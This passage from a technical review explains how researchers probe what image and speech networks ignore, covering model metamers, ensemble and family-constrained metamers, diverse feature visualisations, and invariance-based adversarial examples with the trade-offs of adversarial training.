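Most of these networks were small and learned from a few thousand images or a few dozen objects, so large networks with more varied training might behave differently. The evidence on pretraining is mixed. Biscione and Bowers describe earlier experiments in which VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, recognised characters from other datasets wherever they appeared in the picture. It probably learned this invariance because random cropping shifted the photographs during training. But when Cooper and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the pattern of successes and failures across orientations hardly changed. ImageNet photographs usually show objects from ordinary angles, so they may have taught the network little about unusual ones.

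Perin and Deny cite a 2025 comparison by Ollikka and colleagues on objects in unusual poses, as do Cooper and colleagues. People did better than the best image networks of the time and most vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a high score from a newer model would be hard to interpret because its training photographs may have included the same kinds of object in the same poses. To test transfer, researchers would have to control which poses of an object the model had seen, as Cooper and colleagues did with their 50 aeroplanes.

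## Finding inputs that a network cannot tell apart

Rotation tests and speaker probes each check for a kind of invariance chosen in advance, so they cannot reveal one that nobody thought to test. Researchers can instead fix a response, such as a unit's activation, a layer's activations or the predicted label, and search for very different inputs that produce it.

Different inputs that a network cannot tell apart nearly always exist. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, count the directions in which an input can change without affecting a layer. If the input has d numbers, and r is the rank of the table that lists how fast each unit changes with each input number, then d − r independent directions have no effect, at least for very small changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so if a network turns it into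 1,000 class scores, at least 149,528 directions have no effect on the scores. Finding two different pictures with the same scores therefore doesn't show that a network is bad. It is more useful to ask whether people would give both pictures the same label.

### Making a metamer

Vision scientists use the word "metamers" for stimuli that differ physically but look identical, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, applied the idea to networks for images and speech. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural image or recording. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated them as follows:

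1. Run the natural input through the trained network and record the layer's activations, a.
2. Start a new input as white noise.
3. Run it through the network, record its activations a′ at the same layer, and compute the mismatch ‖a′ − a‖ / ‖a‖.
4. Calculate how each pixel or sound sample affects the mismatch, and adjust them all slightly to reduce it. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
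6. Accept the result only if the activations match far better than those of randomly paired training examples, and the network gives both inputs the same label.

If two inputs produce the same activations at one layer, they also produce the same activations at every later layer, because each later layer receives the same numbers. Earlier layers can respond very differently to them. Skip connections can carry other information past a layer, so in networks that have them, the researchers matched only layers where all the paths meet.

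Suppose a picture has two pixels and the layer has a single unit that adds them. The original picture is (1, 0), so the target is 1. The search starts from the noise (0.2, 0.4), whose sum is 0.6. Both pixels affect the unit equally, so every step raises them by the same amount, and the search ends at (0.4, 0.6). The sum now matches the original, but the difference between the pixels, which the layer ignores, is still −0.2, as it was in the noise. A metamer made this way matches the original in what the layer keeps and retains the starting noise in everything else.

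### How well people recognise them

Feather and colleagues asked people to name what they saw or heard, rather than to judge whether a metamer and its original were identical. People can notice differences that are irrelevant to the task, and a network that only names objects need not preserve those differences. But if the network discards only what people ignore when they name objects, people should be able to name its metamers.

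The experiments covered ten image classifiers. In each experiment, about twenty people assigned images to one of 16 categories. Metamers from early layers resembled the originals, and people recognised them. Recognition fell with depth and was close to the 6% expected from guessing at the latest layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the originals. People's mistakes on them had no detectable pattern.

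The results for speech were similar. Two networks had learned to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip, and people chose from the same 793 words. Late-layer metamers sounded like noise, and people could rarely identify the word. The metamers show that networks of this kind ignore much more than a human listener does, although low manifold capacity for speakers in the late layers of a word recogniser might suggest that the two ignore much the same things.

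People also mostly could not recognise metamers generated from the late layers of self-supervised networks. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make such metamers easier to recognise either.

Adversarial training did help. An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for people to notice that alters the network's answer. In adversarial training, a program keeps generating such examples, and the network learns to give them the original label. (This is different from training against a speaker classifier.) People recognised the late metamers of image networks trained this way much more often, though still less often than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. For speech, altering the network's frequency-by-time picture of the sound worked better than altering the sound wave.

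Robustness alone doesn't explain the benefit. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of the final layer's metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were also compared and were equally robust. One reduced aliasing by blurring its activations before downsampling, and the other had a fixed first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. The version with less aliasing had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at its intermediate layers.

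Other networks were also poor at recognising metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across many networks and layers, other networks generally recognised the same metamers that people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances that neither people nor other networks share. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances, since it makes metamers easier for other networks to recognise.

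### Matching several networks at once

If metamers are hard to recognise because each network has idiosyncratic invariances, a metamer that matches several networks should be easier to recognise, because a change that one network ignores will often affect another. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by cycling through a group of networks, adjusting a picture for ten steps to match each one. One group contained four convolutional networks: AlexNet, two ResNets and the more recent ConvNeXt.

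Metamers from layers 80% of the way through a single network were hard to recognise, as before, but those from groups of convolutional networks remained recognisable, whether or not the networks had been adversarially trained. The researchers report that other networks correctly classified an average of 48% of metamers from early layers, 55% from middle layers and 42% from late layers. In most of their previous experiments, the figure for late layers had been below 20%.

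This supports the idea that the networks differ in what they ignore. If all four ignored the same things, matching all of them would constrain the picture no more than matching one. But the single convolutional network in the comparison was VGG19, which was not in the group, so the gain may partly come from the group's members being individually better. The metamers were tested on about 25 other networks but not on people. The results of Feather and colleagues make it likely that people would do better on these pictures too.

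Groups of transformers worked less well, producing metamers that were hard to recognise. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures, but other networks often misclassified them. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers preserve overall texture while losing finer details that convolutional networks need, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Whether metamers transfer between two networks can also depend on which network they were made for. Toy layer B keeps the word and the speaker, while toy layer A keeps only the word. Any two inputs that match at B must also match at A, but the same word from two different speakers matches at A and differs at B. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, found such asymmetries among 80 image networks fitted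 to predict brain activity in two visual areas. They grouped the networks into 15 families by architecture and generated 9,000 metamers, each made to match all the networks in one family.

On the study's error scale, 0 means an identical predicted response and 1 is the typical difference between unrelated images. The average error was 0.087 within the family that a metamer was made for and 0.413 in other families. The pattern of which families' metamers worked on which others was almost the same for different sets of images, so the differences between architectures are systematic and not accidents of particular searches, at least for predicted brain responses. This study didn't ask people to identify the pictures either.

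### Alien invariance or artefact of the search

A metamer might be unrecognisable because the search failed to find a close match, in which case the network may not treat the two inputs alike. Feather and colleagues found little sign of this. The two inputs' activations usually had correlations close to 1, and the remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Changing the search method altered how the metamers looked, but people still recognised them poorly.

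A more serious concern is that the search returns only one of a vast number of matching inputs, which include the original image and any ordinary photographs that happen to produce the same activations. Starting from noise favours noisy solutions, as in the two-pixel example. A noisy metamer therefore shows that the network ignores some changes that make the object unrecognisable to people, but not that most of the changes it ignores are like that, or that such changes ever occur in photographs. The researchers note that uneven sampling can't explain the failures, but that it could distort comparisons between networks.

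The search can favour natural-looking pictures by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalty made AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, though adversarial training helped more. But when a metamer is recognisable, the reason may be the penalty rather than anything the network preserves, so Feather and colleagues left such penalties out of their main experiments.

The invariance is therefore real, but it involves inputs very unlike the training data. Training only on photographs does not teach a network to treat noise as a person would. Consistent with this, the recognisability of a network's metamers did not predict how well it handled unusual pictures such as line drawings and silhouettes (the correlations on two standard tests were −0.16 and −0.17, neither significant). Metamers are much better evidence that a network is an incomplete model of human perception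 than that it will fail in ordinary use.

Calling these invariances alien also assumes that people have nothing similar, but each person might have idiosyncratic metamers that look like noise to everyone else. Nobody can check this in people with the method used on networks, because it requires the responses and connections of the system under study. *MAME* describes a search for metamers that uses people's perceptual feedback instead. Feather and colleagues argue that idiosyncratic invariances are not inevitable, since adversarial training and reduced aliasing both make them less severe in networks. This is evidence that networks can do without some of these invariances, but it doesn't establish that human brains lack them.

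### Searching around one unit

A metamer matches the activations of a whole layer, but to find out what a single unit tolerates, researchers can search for a varied set of images that all activate it strongly. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) motivate this approach with complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to stripes of a certain width and orientation whatever the position, or phase, of the light and dark bands. If one phase produces a slightly stronger response than the others, a search for the single best image will keep finding that phase, and the cell will appear to respond to no other.

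They therefore optimise a batch of images x₁, …, xₙ together, maximising

Σ yᵢ + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where yᵢ is the unit's response to image i. P(xᵢ) is the probability of the image under a model of natural pictures, and d is the distance between two images, measured in the preceding convolutional layer. The last term rewards the batch for the distance between its two most similar images. The researchers raise λ as far as they can while keeping the average response above 90% of its maximum.

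Using the smallest distance instead of the average prevents the images from clustering. For example, six sets of stripes could have phases spaced 60 degrees apart, or three could share one phase and three the opposite phase. The average separation is 108 degrees in both cases, but the smallest is 60 degrees in the first and 0 in the second.

Cadena and colleagues applied the method to the early and middle layers of VGG-19. In one layer, it increased the smallest distance by a factor of 2 to 100, depending on the unit, while reducing the response by no more than 10%. Units in a copy of the network with random weights were much less invariant, so training produced the invariance.

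The units ranged between two extremes. Some detected textures, such as a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the grid's position or orientation. Others detected shapes in particular places, such as a circle in the lower half of the unit's patch, but tolerated changes in the shape's colour and size. ResNet-50 had far fewer texture units in its corresponding layers, although it learned from the same photographs and classifies them about as accurately.

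In stretch-and-squeeze, Tausani and colleagues search for images that are far from a reference image but still activate a unit. They can measure the distance in pixels or in the activations of any earlier layer. If a is the vector of these pixel values or activations and u is the unit's response, the search maximises ‖a − a_ref‖ (the stretch) and minimises |u − u_ref| (the squeeze), where a_ref and u_ref are the values for the reference image.

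Each candidate image comes from a generator, a network that turns 4,096 numbers into a natural-looking image. An evolutionary algorithm varies those numbers and keeps the candidates that best combine the two goals. The method needs only the responses to each image, not the network's weights, so it could in principle work on neurons in a living brain. It produced similar images when the researchers measured the stretch using only 100 of a layer's units.

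They mostly targeted the output units of ResNet-50, such as the one for "cup", and stretched at three depths. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. These descriptions are the researchers' impressions, but a classifier identified the stretched layer from the images with over 80% accuracy for an adversarially trained network and nearly 100% for an ordinary one.

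The late-layer search maximised the difference in that layer while keeping the cup unit's response similar, and it found cups seen from different angles. The layer must therefore respond quite differently to those angles, while the output unit's response changes little. This fits the finding of Bakry and colleagues that AlexNet's internal layers keep pose information and its output layer discards much of it.

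Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to sort such images, made from natural photographs, into 12 categories. Images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 were easier to recognise than the ordinary network's at every depth. But the advantage shrank with depth, because stretching later layers made its images harder to recognise and the ordinary network's easier. In this respect, adversarial training made the network's tolerance more like people's for pixel changes than for more abstract ones. The result depends on the kind of training. When training limited the change to each pixel instead of the overall change, similarly trained networks could recognise the images just as well or better at later depths.

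These images are not comparable to metamers. Matching one unit's response leaves almost everything else in the network free to vary, and the search is designed to change the image as far as it can while keeping that response about the same. Another category's score could also rise above the cup unit's, so the network might not label the picture a cup. Even the target unit's response was only roughly constant. When the researchers stretched the pixels, it fell by an average of 34% from its level for the reference image. The generator also strongly biases the results toward natural-looking pictures, which is one of the things Feather and colleagues wanted to avoid.

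### The same scores with different content

Ignoring a change in noise or brightness is harmless if the label stays the same. Excessive invariance means failing to respond to a change that does alter the right answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define an invariance-based adversarial example as an input x* for which

G(x*) = G(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x),

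where x is the original input, o is the correct label according to a person or other authority, and G is a layer, the class scores or the final label.

One way to find inputs that a network cannot tell apart, without a search, is to build an invertible network, in which every step can be undone. In one such network, the last layer has as many numbers as the image, and the image can be computed exactly from them. The network uses some of these numbers, s, as its class scores and ignores the rest, n. It misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, so the design did not make it unusually inaccurate.

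The researchers took s from one photograph and n from another, then ran the network backwards to produce the picture with those values. The same method works in the two-pixel example, with s as the sum of the pixels and n as the first minus the second. Combining s = 1 from (1, 0) with n = −0.4 from (0.2, 0.6) gives (0.3, 0.7), which resembles the second picture but has the same score as the first. With real photographs, the result looked like the photograph that supplied n, but all 1,000 class scores were exactly those of the photograph that supplied s. A step-by-step search produced similar results for ResNet-152, which is not invertible, though the scores matched only approximately.

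These pictures look fairly natural, so they are harder to dismiss as meaningless noise. But they are still artificial combinations, since a real photograph of a dog would normally produce dog-like values in both s and n. The network gives each picture the same answer as the photograph that supplied its scores, even though the content is different. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same picture can also count as an ordinary adversarial example when it is compared with the photograph that supplied its appearance, because the answer has changed while the content has stayed the same.

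They blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which trains s to predict the label but doesn't require it to use every feature that indicates the label. Suppose each training picture of a digit also contains one bright pixel whose position indicates the digit. Then s can predict the label perfectly from that pixel alone. The network still retains all the information in the picture, but the digit's shape is left in n, which doesn't affect the answer.

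Their remedy is to train the network against a second classifier, as Adi and colleagues did to remove the speaker. Here the second classifier tries to predict the label from n, which should contain only nuisances. Any clue to the label then has to move into s. (They also add a term that encourages a simple statistical distribution for n.)

They tested this on handwritten digits with two kinds of planted clue: the telltale pixel, which they removed at test time, and a background texture specific to each digit, which they reassigned at random.

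| Network | Errors after removing the pixel | Errors after shuffling the textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, usual training | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, usual training | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, new objective | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All three networks made almost no errors while the clue was present. Comparing the two invertible networks isolates the effect of the objective, which reduced errors substantially but still left many. The planted clue wasn't a nuisance during training, so training on the labels alone could not make the networks use the shape instead.

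### When robustness hides a change of label

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore all changes up to a certain size. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that some of those changes can alter the right answer. For a network f that classifies x correctly, they define two kinds of failure within a distance ε of x:

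- **Too sensitive:** f(x*) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that a change this small leaves the true label alone.
- **Too invariant:** f(x*) = f(x), although people give x* a different valid label.

Unlike Jacobsen and colleagues, they limit the size of the change. Without a limit, one could replace an 8 with an unrelated image of another digit that the network misreads as an 8, which would reveal only an ordinary mistake.

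The trade-off arises because the size of a pixel change does not reliably indicate whether the correct label changes. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the label is "bright" if the first exceeds 0.5, whatever the second. Let the size of a change be the largest change to either pixel, and start from (0.8, 0.5). A network trained to ignore changes of up to 0.4 must label (0.4, 0.5) as bright, which is wrong. A network trained to ignore only changes of up to 0.25 avoids that error, but its training does not prevent it from mislabelling (0.8, 1.0), where only the irrelevant second pixel has changed. Any limit large enough to cover that harmless change also covers changes to the first pixel that alter the correct label.

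A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself. Such a distance would always put pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels, so one could classify any picture perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

They tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because in 2020 it was the only image task on which networks could withstand large changes. Their program took a digit, found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied over parts of the difference. One method changed as few pixels as possible, about 25 on average when it succeeded. Another changed each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. One of the researchers also edited some digits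 by hand.

Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program succeeded for 55% of digits when it changed few pixels, for 21% with the 0.3 limit and for 37% with the 0.4 limit. Editing by hand succeeded for 26% with the 0.3 limit and 88% with the 0.4 limit.

The researchers took the digits whose label had changed and measured how often each network agreed with the new label people gave. The table compares an ordinary network, a network adversarially trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and Binary-ABS, a classifier that uses a different defence.

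| Change to the digit | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The ordinary network agreed with people most often in every row. Agreement was lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller change is less likely to affect a network's answer, even when it changes people's. The percentages come from small numbers of digits, but the researchers also trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes, and agreement with people fell as the changes grew. Even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

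A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't prevent this. One defence was proven to give the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, which is about chance. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the change.

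These networks score well on normal test digits because MNIST digits are upright and centred, so crude features that survive large changes can still predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the adversarial training made such clues less reliable, and the networks' answers then matched people's more often. But networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

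This can be consistent with Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made a network's invariances more like people's. They matched whole layers, whereas Tramèr and colleagues looked only at the final label, and a layer can respond to a change too small to alter the label. Tramèr and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that robust networks rarely give similar class scores to pictures with different true labels.

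The size of the changes matters too. Tausani and colleagues used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to withstand changes to photographs with an overall size of up to 3. When Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, the change had a size of 19. Training within the smaller limit is unlikely to teach a network to ignore such a replacement, though hiding a smaller object would take a smaller change.

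### Training against both failures

A network could also learn from examples of both failures. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried this on MNIST, using the hand-edited digits from the 2020 work as the test of excessive invariance:

| Training | Unaltered digits | Small changes that keep the label | Changes that alter the label |
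|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Against changes that keep the label | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Against both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows reproduce the trade-off. Training against both failures gives a better balance but doesn't remove the trade-off, since the network gains about 13 points on one test and loses about 10 on the other. Each of these tests used only 100 images, so the differences amount to about a dozen digits.

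The order of training also mattered. When the researchers trained a network first against changes that keep the label and then on changes that alter it, its accuracy on the first kind fell from 88.9% to 52.1%. The labels mattered even more. The program that altered the digits assigned unreliable labels, and an ordinary network retrained on them classified only 7.9% of unaltered digits correctly. The versions that worked needed ten people to label 500 altered digits. This is easy for handwritten digits but would be much harder for photographs in a thousand categories, where there are far more ways to change a label.
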